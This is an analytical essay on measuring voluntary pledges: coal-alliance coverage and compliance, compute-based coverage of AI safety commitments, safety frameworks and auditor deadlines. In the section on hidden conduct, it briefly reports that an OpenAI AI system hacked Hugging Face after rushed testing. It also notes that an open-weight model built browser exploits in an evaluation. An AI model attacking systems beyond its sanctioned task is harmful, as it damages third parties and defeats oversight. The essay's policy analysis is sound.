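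The example also assumes that every developer can cause a disaster, whoever is ahead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make the same assumption in their main model of an AI race, but also try a version in which only the winner can cause one. The leader matters far more in that version. Suppose the example's invented percentages, including the leader's 6%, are each developer's chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and that the leader has a 60% chance of winning and the other four have 10% each. The total chance of a disaster is then 4.4%, and signatures from everyone except the leader reduce it only to 3.8%.

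Finally, the example holds the outsider's behaviour constant, although a pledge might make outsiders more careful or less.

### Whether one absentee makes a pledge worthless

Some people argue that a pledge on AI safety achieves nothing unless every capable developer joins. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty against building AI far beyond human ability. It similarly names countries outside the agreement as one reason the treaty might fail, and relies on enforcement against them.

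In the five-developer example, the objection is right only if the outsider is almost certain to cause a disaster. If the outsider's yearly chance of causing one were 50%, the four signatures would lower the joint chance only from 54% to 51%, and at 100% they would make no difference. At 2% or even 6%, they remove a large part of the danger. People who disagree about whether a partial pledge is worth having may be disagreeing about how dangerous the absent developer is.

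Gan's model gives a similar answer with much higher risks. If one of the three companies slows to the pace that is best for all three together, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, after allowing for its rivals' response. A rule holding all three to that pace would cut it to 6%. Gan does not report what happens if only two slow down, but the paper's formula gives about 40% if the third keeps racing at the same speed. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, but they suggest that an agreement missing one company can still achieve about half the benefit of a full one.

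Two frontier developers have used a version of the objection to explain the limits of what they will do alone. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Google also says some of its safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

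Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument, since it excuses them from precautions that their rivals do not take. The argument is also only partly right. In the example with equal developers, one company that cuts its chance from 2% to 0.5% lowers the joint chance from 9.6% to 8.2%. That gain is real but modest, and a company might reasonably ask whether it justifies losing ground to competitors.

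The objection is much stronger for weapons, where an attacker can look for the least protected model. The Seoul commitments could make an accidental catastrophe less likely even without DeepSeek and Alibaba, provided the signatories become more careful. They offer less protection against someone who wants help with a biological weapon. Anyone can download several of the Chinese models, and a developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies on other people's computers. Unless the absent companies add strong safeguards, refusals by the signatories' models may delay this misuse only until the downloadable models are capable enough to help.

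## Calculating the share that signatories account for

Coverage is the signatories' share of the total that matters:

coverage = signatories' amount ÷ world amount

For the coal alliance, the amount is the electricity that countries generate from coal in a year. The Powering Past Coal Alliance's *Progress on Coal Transition Factsheet* (2025) instead gives the share of countries that have signed, describing the 62 members at the time as "almost one third of all countries".

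The present 65 members make up 33% of the world's roughly 195 countries but generate 11% of its coal power. Counting members therefore overstates coverage about threefold, because the average country generates about three times as much coal power as the average member. According to *Global Electricity Review 2026*, by the energy think tank Ember, the world generated 10,476 terawatt-hours from coal in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), or about 54 terawatt-hours per country. Members averaged about 18 and non-members about 72.

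The calculation leaves out the alliance's provinces, cities and companies to avoid double counting. A German utility's power stations, for instance, are already included in Germany's total.

### Coal coverage from 2019 to 2025

The earliest of the three published coverage figures, from *Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019), is based on capacity, which is the most that power stations can produce at any moment. The other two, from *Coal-exit alliance must confront freeriding sectors to propel Paris-aligned momentum* (Bi, Bauer and Jewell, 2023) and from Hoppe and Scheewel, are based on electricity generated. A plant that stands idle for most of the year counts in full towards capacity but adds little to generation.

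| Date | Government members counted | Coverage | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 national, 22 provinces, states and cities | 4.4% | Coal plant capacity |
| April 2022 | 48 national | 6.1% | Coal-fired electricity |
| 2025 | 65 national | 11% | Coal-fired electricity |
| 2025, without the United States | 64 national | About 4% | Coal-fired electricity |

The first two rows make growth up to 2022 look slower than it was. According to Bi and colleagues, the 6.1% was more than double the 2019 share, so the 2019 share must have been about 3% or less. In the capacity data, national governments alone had a similar share. The 14 national members that still had coal plants in 2019 had about 63 gigawatts in total, roughly 3% of the 2020 world total implied by Bi and colleagues' figures. Most of the difference between 3% and 4.4% probably comes from provinces and states, such as South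 Chungcheong in South Korea, whose national government had not yet joined.

A few signatories account for most of the growth in the alliance's coverage. According to Jewell and colleagues, Germany had about as much coal capacity in 2019 as all the existing members combined, so it roughly doubled the coverage when it joined that September. The United States had an even larger effect. Ember reports that American coal generation rose by 85 terawatt-hours, or 13%, in 2025. That implies an increase from about 650 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 740 in 2025, when it made up 7% of the world's coal power. The other 64 members therefore account for about 4%, though the true figure could be between 3% and 5% because the published percentages are rounded.

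Leaving out the United States barely changes the share of countries that have joined, which is still 33%, but that share then overstates coverage about eightfold. The results with and without the United States are both worth reporting while its membership is little more than nominal.

The 4% is lower than the 6.1% of 2022, although the alliance has gained 16 members since then even without the United States. The two figures come from different studies, but a likely reason for the fall is that members have been closing plants, as they promised, which reduces coverage. The United Kingdom had 15 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2019, more than any other national member at the time. It burned no coal for power in 2025, so it adds nothing to that year's coverage.

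The reverse happened in the United States, where extra coal power in 2025 raised the alliance's coverage by about 0.7 percentage points. Coverage measures signatories' share of the problem, so a rise may be bad news. One solution is to calculate coverage for a fixed year, such as the year before the pledge began, so that later closures don't affect it.

### Members with no coal plants

The number of members overstates how much coal power the alliance covers. In 2019, 24 of its 52 government members had no coal plants, including Belgium and Scotland, which had closed theirs in 2016, before the alliance existed. Meanwhile, 18 countries produced more than 90% of the world's coal power.

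China generated 55% of the world's coal power in 2025, and China and India together generated 69%, according to Ember. If every other country joined the alliance, 99% of countries would be members, but they would account for only 31% of coal power. If India alone joined, the members' share would rise from 11% to about 25%.

Members without coal plants also promise not to build any, which could matter in a country such as Senegal or Ethiopia if it would otherwise have chosen coal for its growing electricity supply. A share based on present coal generation doesn't reflect that promise. The capacity of planned coal plants would be a better measure, though it would also be zero for a country with no plans.

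The base for the share should match what the pledge restricts. The alliance's factsheet says that 164 countries, "covering more than two-thirds of the global economy", have no planned coal plants or have promised not to build new ones. Economic output is a poor guide to coal use, because a large economy may run mostly on gas and nuclear power while a smaller one may depend on coal. The claim also combines countries that made a promise with countries that merely have no coal plants planned.

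### How much computing power each developer uses

AI has no agreed equivalent of the terawatt-hour. Computing power comes closest, since developers need it to train models and to run them for customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, measures it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. For Google and Meta, the estimates cover only the divisions that develop frontier models. The last column shows each estimate divided by a world total of 16 million.

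| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

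The world total is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but some had not yet been installed. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share is 31% of the chips sold, 38% of those running with a three-month delay, and 51% with a six-month delay.

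These estimates do not include the Chinese developers. Epoch AI (2026) started with the largest American companies, partly because it knew the American industry better. It also has no good estimate of what Microsoft and Amazon use for their own models.

The AI figures go out of date quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. The order of the five companies in late 2026 could therefore differ from the order in the table. Coal fleets change much more slowly, so a year-old coverage figure is still useful for coal but may not be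 for AI.

### Who owns the computing power

Estimates based on chip ownership give different shares, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 25% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and Meta roughly 10%. Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners.

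Much of the computing power these companies own has little to do with frontier models. About half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which includes renting to other companies. Meta uses a large part of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the developer using them, so a developer can have one of the world's best models and almost no computing power by this measure.

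The Chinese share may be too low because it leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, against 72% for the United States. Their estimate is based on where chips are located, regardless of who owns them.

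For pledges about how companies train and release models, the computing power signatories use is the better basis for calculating their share. Ownership of computing power is more relevant to a pledge that asks cloud companies to check their customers or cut off dangerous ones.

### Users, leading models and downloads

The number of people a developer reaches is a separate measure from its computing power. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, said a month later that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Both developers have signed all three Western pledges, so each pledge covers companies with more than a billion users.

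It is hard to turn those figures into a percentage because many people use both products, one company counts users by the week and the other by the month, and there is no reliable world total that counts each person once. User numbers also leave out models that run inside other companies' software. An unreleased model may have no outside users at all, even if it is its developer's most dangerous. User numbers are therefore a better basis for calculating the signatories' share when the concern is scams than when it is severe risks.

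Another option is to count the developers with a model near the top of a capability index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2, made by Anthropic, set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in autumn 2026. But an analyst has to decide how far below 174 a model can score for its developer to be counted.

The choice of cut-off can determine the calculated share. If the cut-off includes only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three Western pledges have 100% coverage. The White House Accord's coverage falls to a third if the cut-off is low enough to include all fifteen developers on the earlier list. Anyone reporting such a figure should state the cut-off and, ideally, show how the figure changes with it.

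Models that aren't the best available can also do harm. In a test by Epoch AI, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did so by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

Downloads of open-weight models (those with published trained parameters) would show more of this danger. Anthropic's share of downloads would be zero, because it does not publish Claude's parameters, while several Chinese developers would have far larger shares than they do when measured by computing power. Downloads would be a sensible base for a pledge on safeguards in downloadable models.

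But download counts are a rough measure of use. One download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and automated systems may download the same model repeatedly. People can also use an open-weight model through a website without downloading anything. A large total for old, weak models would have little bearing on severe risks, so a useful figure would count only models above some capability level.

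### The EU Code: many signatories, few frontier developers

The European Commission lists 22 signatories to the safety chapter of the EU Code, including xAI, but only seven of them are among the fifteen developers. Because the chapter applies only to the most advanced models, the other fifteen signatories resemble the coal alliance's members without coal plants. They include Fastweb, Bria AI and Pleias, which are not known for frontier models. Some, such as IBM and Cohere, develop their own models and might one day have one advanced enough for the chapter to apply. For now, 22 is probably about three times the number of companies whose behaviour the chapter affects.

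This overstatement differs slightly from the one for coal because the number of countries is roughly known, while there is no definitive list of companies that could sign the EU Code. The 22 signatories could be most of those companies or a small share of them. The safest comparison is between all signatories and those that have something for the chapter to restrict.

Measuring by computing power gives a more favourable result. Of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, only Meta has not accepted the safety chapter. The other four used about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 32% of the 16 million in operation. This share is a minimum because it leaves out the computing power that Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral use for their own models. Seven signatories are on the list of developers, including three of the world's largest users of computing power. The other 15 signatories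 can't be adding much to the total.

### The White House Accord: six signatories with much of the frontier

The White House Accord has the fewest signatories of the pledges, with six. Five of them are the developers covered by Epoch AI's estimates, which indicate that together they used about 38% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The sixth, Nvidia, adds little to that share as a model developer.

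Even 38% may understate how much of the frontier the accord covers. A lot of the remaining computing power goes to other work, such as recommending videos, generating images, and doing research in biology and robotics. A narrower total would include only the computing power that frontier developers use. Nobody has published one, but existing estimates allow a rough calculation.

If all the computing power owned by Chinese companies, about 1 million H100-equivalents, went to frontier models, the accord's developers would have 6.1 million out of 7.1 million, or 86%. If the Chinese amount were twice as large, in line with the 10% of chips that have gone to China, the accord's share would be 75%. These totals leave out Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI thinks their in-house developers are much less advanced than Google's and Meta's and presumably use much less computing power. If the two together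 used as much as Meta does, the accord's share would still be about 67%.

All three results are much higher than one third, the share of developers on the list that signed (five of fifteen). The calculation is crude and may undercount the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. But those companies would need about 6 million H100-equivalents, several times what they appear to own, to match the developers that signed the accord.

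The accord looks weaker when measured by who owns the computing power. Among the signatories, Google, Meta and xAI own about 38% of the world's AI computing power, while OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, none of which signed, own about 36%. These three also run some of the signatories' models for their own customers, an overlap that a count of signatories would miss. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models in its cloud business might add 25% to OpenAI's total, on machines that OpenAI doesn't control.

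### The four pledges side by side

The table gives approximate coverage for each pledge, based on computing power at the end of 2025. The share that Microsoft and Amazon own is a range because the published figures give only their combined total with Oracle. Oracle is the smallest of the five large owners, so it should have no more than Meta's 10%, which leaves Microsoft and Amazon with between 26% and 36% together.

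| Pledge | Signatories | Of the fifteen developers | Computing power used | Computing power owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 20 | 10 | At least 38% | 64–74% |
| EU Code, safety chapter | 22 | 7 | At least 32% | 54–64% |
| White House Accord | 6 | 5 | About 38% | About 38% |
| Chinese commitments | 17 | At least 2 | Not known | About 5% at most |

The Chinese commitments have almost three times as many signatories as the accord but cover much less computing power. Even if every Chinese owner of AI chips had signed, coverage by ownership would be just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The commitments still matter because their signatories include DeepSeek, whose open-weight models people use around the world.

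Whether the EU Code or the accord has greater coverage also depends on the measure. The accord appears to be ahead on computing power used, because Meta signed it but refused to sign the EU Code. The EU Code is well ahead on computing power owned, because Microsoft and Amazon signed it but not the accord. An organiser promoting either pledge could therefore choose the measure that favours it and still report accurate figures.

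The accord's lead in computing power used is also uncertain and too small to mean much. It depends on Meta's estimated 1 million H100-equivalents, and the EU Code would overtake the accord if Microsoft and Amazon together used more than that for their own models. Most errors in the estimates would not eliminate the much larger difference between 38% and 5%.

### How to report the result

A useful coverage figure comes with the measure, the date and the names of the largest non-signatories. For the coal alliance, it could read: "In 2025, the 65 national members generated 11% of the world's coal power, or about 4% without the United States. The largest non-members were China, with 55%, and India, with about 14%."

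For the White House Accord, the statement might read: "At the end of 2025, the developers that later signed were using about 38% of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 31% to 51%. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the rest, have not signed, and neither has any Chinese developer." The range covers only uncertainty about how many chips were running, so even this wording is more precise than the evidence supports.

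Which absent developers to name depends on the danger being assessed, because a developer's share of computing power may not match its share of the risk. For misuse of downloadable models, it is more important to name DeepSeek and Alibaba, however few chips they own, than Microsoft and Amazon.

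## Checking whether signatories did what they promised

Coverage measures only how much activity a pledge could affect. The White House Accord covers 38% of computing power, but that matters little if its signatories ignore the accord.

Checking also gives a voluntary pledge much of its force. Wildeford argued in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies have a reason to keep such promises because breaking them can lead to public outrage and government action, though this depends on governments and the public paying attention.

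### Separating broken promises from missing evidence

The checker first has to break a pledge down into acts that can be verified. In the coal declaration, closing existing plants and building no new ones can be verified, while encouraging other countries to join is too vague to test. Each act also needs a date, because a signatory hasn't broken a promise that isn't due yet. If the text gives no date, the checker has to choose one and say so.

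Reviewers should judge a signatory against the wording it agreed to, even if it later changes its own policy. According to Wildeford, Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then removed that promise in early 2025. A reviewer who checked Google's conduct only against its policy at the time would find no breach in either year.

The next step is to gather public evidence on each act and give it one of four marks:

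- **Done:** there is evidence that the signatory did it.
- **Broken:** there is evidence that the signatory did not do it, or did the opposite.
- **No evidence:** the date has passed and nothing public settles the matter.
- **Not yet due:** the date is still to come.

The third mark matters most for AI, where much of the promised work happens inside companies. Suppose a company has made ten promises that are now due. Public documents show that it kept five and broke one, and there is no evidence about the other four. Its record then lies between two limits:

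lowest possible score = acts done ÷ acts due

highest possible score = (acts done + acts with no evidence) ÷ acts due

The company kept five of its ten promises and broke one, and the outcome of the other four is unknown, so it kept between 50% and 90% of them. Scoring it at 50% would count the four unknowns as failures, and scoring it at 83% (five out of six) would leave them out.

A company that promised to publish a document by a certain date and did not do so has broken that promise, whatever it has done in private.

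### Coal use against the alliance's timetable

Hoppe and Scheewel compared two figures for each of 20 countries, ten of them members of the coal alliance. The first is the average yearly change in coal's share of the country's electricity between 2017, when the alliance began, and 2025. The second is the constant yearly change needed to bring that share from its 2017 level to zero by the alliance's deadline. For example, a country with a 2030 deadline that got 39% of its electricity from coal in 2017 would need to cut that share by 3 percentage points a year.

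Countries outside the alliance have not accepted a deadline. For them, the second figure is the pace they would need to match the members' commitments.

| Country | Member of the alliance | Observed yearly change (percentage points) | Needed yearly change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Since 2017 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| United States | Since 2023 | −1.7 | −2.3 |
| South Korea | Since 2025 | −1.8 | −3.5 |
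| China | No | −1.6 | −2.9 |
| Vietnam | No | +1.7 | −1.5 |

Seven of the ten members kept up with the needed pace or beat it. The other three, the United States, Germany and South Korea, burn the most coal in the group, and most of the alliance's coal power is in countries that are behind schedule. A count of compliant countries, like a count of members, therefore doesn't show how much coal each country burns.

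None of the ten non-members cut coal's share as fast as needed, and in five of them it rose. On a simple average, coal's share fell by 1.4 percentage points a year in member countries, which needed a fall of 1.5, and by 0.3 points in non-members, which needed 2.6. These averages don't show whether membership contributed to the difference.

The comparison starts in 2017 for every country, regardless of when it joined. South Korea signed in November 2025, so nearly all of its shortfall dates from before it signed. Its future task is also harder than it appears from the table. Coal provided about 45% of its electricity in 2017 and, at the observed pace, about 31% in 2025. Reaching zero by 2030 would now require a fall of about 6 percentage points a year. Germany is behind the pace needed to reach zero by 2030 but ahead of the pace needed to meet its own later date.

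An eight-year average can also hide a recent change of direction. The American figure of −1.7 mostly reflects years before the country joined, and it doesn't show that coal generation rose in 2025.

Coal's share of a country's electricity can fall even as the country burns more coal. If a country generates 60 of its 100 units of electricity from coal, and later 75 of 150, coal's share drops from 60% to 50% while coal power grows by a quarter. China's falling share is therefore compatible with rising coal use. The declaration asks governments to end coal power, so the amount generated is worth checking alongside the share. The figures also can't show whether members have kept their promise to build no new plants.

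National climate plans, which countries submit under the Paris Agreement and update every few years, provide a different kind of evidence. Hoppe and Scheewel found that the latest plans from New Zealand and Norway, both alliance members, do not mention phasing out coal. Morocco's plan does, with a date of 2040 if the country receives enough foreign support.

The declaration doesn't require members to put coal in these plans, so New Zealand and Norway have not broken it by leaving coal out. Norway has no coal plants left to close. The omission matters more for New Zealand, which still burns some coal, but New Zealand should still be marked "no evidence".

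### The 2023 White House commitments

The 2026 accord is too new to have much of a record, but companies had made similar promises before. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could use to run a copy of the model.

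In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators taken from the original wording of the eight commitments. They searched for what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company received 1 point for an indicator if its own documents showed that it had met it, and 0 otherwise. News reports and leaks did not count.

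Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. One commitment is to "empower" trust and safety teams, which the researchers took to mean that a company identifies such a team and gives it enough resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection, a start-up, met that test.

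The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple was last with 13%. Five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord are in the study, and they averaged 71%. The sixth, xAI, never signed the 2023 commitments.

A zero in the study could mean that a company did nothing, that it did the work without publishing anything, or that the search missed the document. Because the study scores "no evidence" the same as "broken", the 53% average does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises, and the study's scores are close to the lowest possible score in the formula above.

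The scores are not a strict minimum, though, because some of the scoring was generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies also averaged 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them had no models that produce either and got those points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%.

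The first seven companies to sign, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues thought the gap more likely arose because the first group's business practices already suited the commitments than because that group had longer to publish its documents, since both groups had more than 15 months.

The date of signing may matter less than the kind of company. Inflection was in the first group but scored 37%, below the second group's average. The other six early signatories are large developers and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the ten companies outside the forum. Some of those ten mainly build products on other companies' models, so promises about protecting model weights hardly apply to them. They resemble coal alliance members that have no coal plants,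 except that the scoring counts this against them.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which have since signed the accord. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be right, because no company met all three indicators, and even if the other five companies had each met two, the average would have been only 21%.

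Rewards for outsiders who report flaws came next, with an average score of 34% and eight companies scoring zero. These low scores are harder to explain as undisclosed work, because a reward scheme needs publicity to attract reports. Results were even worse on two individual indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

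These scores describe 2024. In May 2026, for instance, Google and Microsoft agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, which might now earn them the point for sharing information with the government.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The main promise in the Seoul commitments is easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of the frameworks. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies that had published one, all of them Seoul signatories.

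| First published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Google |
| Around the Paris summit, February 2025 | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (as a draft) |
| By December 2025 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia |
| Not on METR's list | IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI |

At least eight of the 20 signatories had published a framework by about the time of the summit, though one was a draft. Three had published theirs before or around the time they signed, so the promise required little new work from them. The other five frameworks appeared around the summit, which suggests that the deadline prompted companies to publish. Wildeford, who was in Paris at the time, saw the flurry of announcements as a sign that the industry took its commitments seriously.

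All seven American developers on the earlier list of fifteen have published a framework. The signatories that have not are among the smaller or less advanced companies and the Chinese developers. Mistral is the main Western developer without a published framework. It has signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, which requires a framework for its most advanced models, so it may have one that it shows only to officials. That would not satisfy the Seoul commitments, which require the framework to be public.

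Zhipu's status is disputed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, counts it as having published a framework, which would bring the total to 13. The two organisations may have searched different material or disagreed about what counts as a framework. It is worth checking more than one list, and Chinese-language sources for a Chinese company, before marking a promise as broken.

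#### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework fulfills only part of what the companies promised in the Seoul text. The framework must also include risk thresholds and a promise to halt if the company can't stay below them. METR recorded which frameworks include these elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
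| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all three. These six are half of the companies with a framework and 30% of the 20 signatories. The count is approximate because METR's capability thresholds differ slightly from the risk thresholds in the Seoul text. It is also based on the framework versions available in December 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its framework two months later.

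Cohere's framework lacks all three elements. It covers malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as discriminatory decisions and insecure code. These are real problems, but the Seoul commitments were about severe risks from frontier models. A tally of published frameworks counts Cohere's the same as Google's.

A Californian law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. A framework that these companies publish or keep online under the law is therefore no longer good evidence that they are keeping a voluntary promise.

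#### Whether companies follow them

The Future of Life Institute also assessed how far companies carry out what their frameworks describe. Its indicator covers eight developers, six of which signed in Seoul.

| Developer | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published and substantially carried out |
| xAI | Published and substantially carried out |
| OpenAI | Published, work in progress |
| Zhipu | Published, work in progress |
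| Google | Published, extent unclear |
| Meta | Published, extent unclear |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign |
| Alibaba | Did not sign |

The top two marks rely on the companies' own answers to a survey, so the ranking is less informative than it looks. Google and Meta could be doing as much as xAI without having reported it in a form the institute could use. "Extent unclear", an example of the "no evidence" mark, should not count as a worse result than "work in progress".

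A company can also fully implement an undemanding framework. xAI shares the top mark for implementation with Anthropic, but METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework. A good mark means that a company is following its own framework, so the framework's contents need a separate check.

### Work that outsiders cannot see

Companies can fairly object that public evidence undercounts what they do, because only one of the eight commitments of 2023, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept the others without leaving public evidence. It might withhold details of how it protects its model weights because they would help a thief, or it might lack permission to reveal information it shared with a government or another company.

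Companies have described more of their work when journalists have asked. A year after the first commitments, MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories, and all except Inflection replied. Their answers indicated progress on testing models for weaknesses, marking AI-generated content and funding safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and reporting to the public. Wang and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions from published documents, so the low scores they gave companies in those areas are less likely to be due only to secrecy.

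But companies can keep poor conduct secret as well as good. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before one of its AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, company emails seen by the newspaper showed that executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. A score based only on OpenAI's own publications would have missed this. The possibility that a company did good work without disclosing it therefore does not justify scoring an unknown as "done".

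Wang and colleagues argue that companies could disclose more without harming their security. For each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so some disclosure is evidently possible. Anthropic, for example, publicly stated that it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company can confirm that a safeguard exists, and let an outsider test it, without publishing how it works.

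### The first deadlines under the White House Accord

The accord addresses this problem by requiring an outside auditor, but its original text gave no dates. The government then set up a task force to oversee the accord. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December it met the six signatories, and the White House published five dated commitments.

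These dates, set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), make the accord much easier to check. The last column of the table suggests what public evidence would show whether each date was met.

| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's remit and the name of its head |
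| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and what it may examine |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, or an auditor's confirmation |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | A statement that it met and what it concluded |

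On 6 December 2026, all five were still "not yet due". None of the six companies appears to have named an auditor under the accord by then. We can infer little from this, because the deadline was still more than three weeks away and the White House statement does not seem to require the companies to name their auditors publicly.

OpenAI's preparation is the most visible. It announced in November that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin independent assessments of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which an outsider would need to judge an auditor's independence. The assessments are a pilot and should not count as meeting the deadline unless OpenAI presents one of these organisations as its auditor.

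Some of the other commitments may also need little new work. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what the accord calls for. A company that already has a safety team could meet the first deadline by renaming that team.

The wording leaves other easy ways to comply. The companies must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The White House, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, said the companies "will aim to have" the board committee meet by 31 January, so a company whose committee meets in March could say that it had tried. The internal controls are to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", but the Chinese news outlet IT之家 reported in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*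 (2026) that nobody had yet fully defined those areas. An auditor can't confirm that a control covers everything it should until somebody defines them.

All six companies could therefore meet every deadline before any auditor has reported a finding. The marks in February 2027 will show whether the companies have set up the arrangements they promised, but it will take longer to judge whether those arrangements work. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, listing what they did about each one. For the accord, that would be at the end of March 2027.

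## Estimating what signatories would have done anyway

A signatory can keep its promise in full without the pledge having changed anything. The United Kingdom stopped burning coal for power on time, but it had already chosen its closing date when it helped launch the Powering Past Coal Alliance. The effect of a pledge is the difference between what signatories did and the counterfactual:

effect = what signatories did − what they would have done without the pledge

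Nobody can observe what signatories would have done anyway, so analysts have to estimate it. A simple but imperfect method is to compare signatories with non-signatories. In the countries that Hoppe and Scheewel compared, coal's share of electricity fell 1.1 percentage points a year faster among members than among non-members, which might suggest that the alliance caused the difference.

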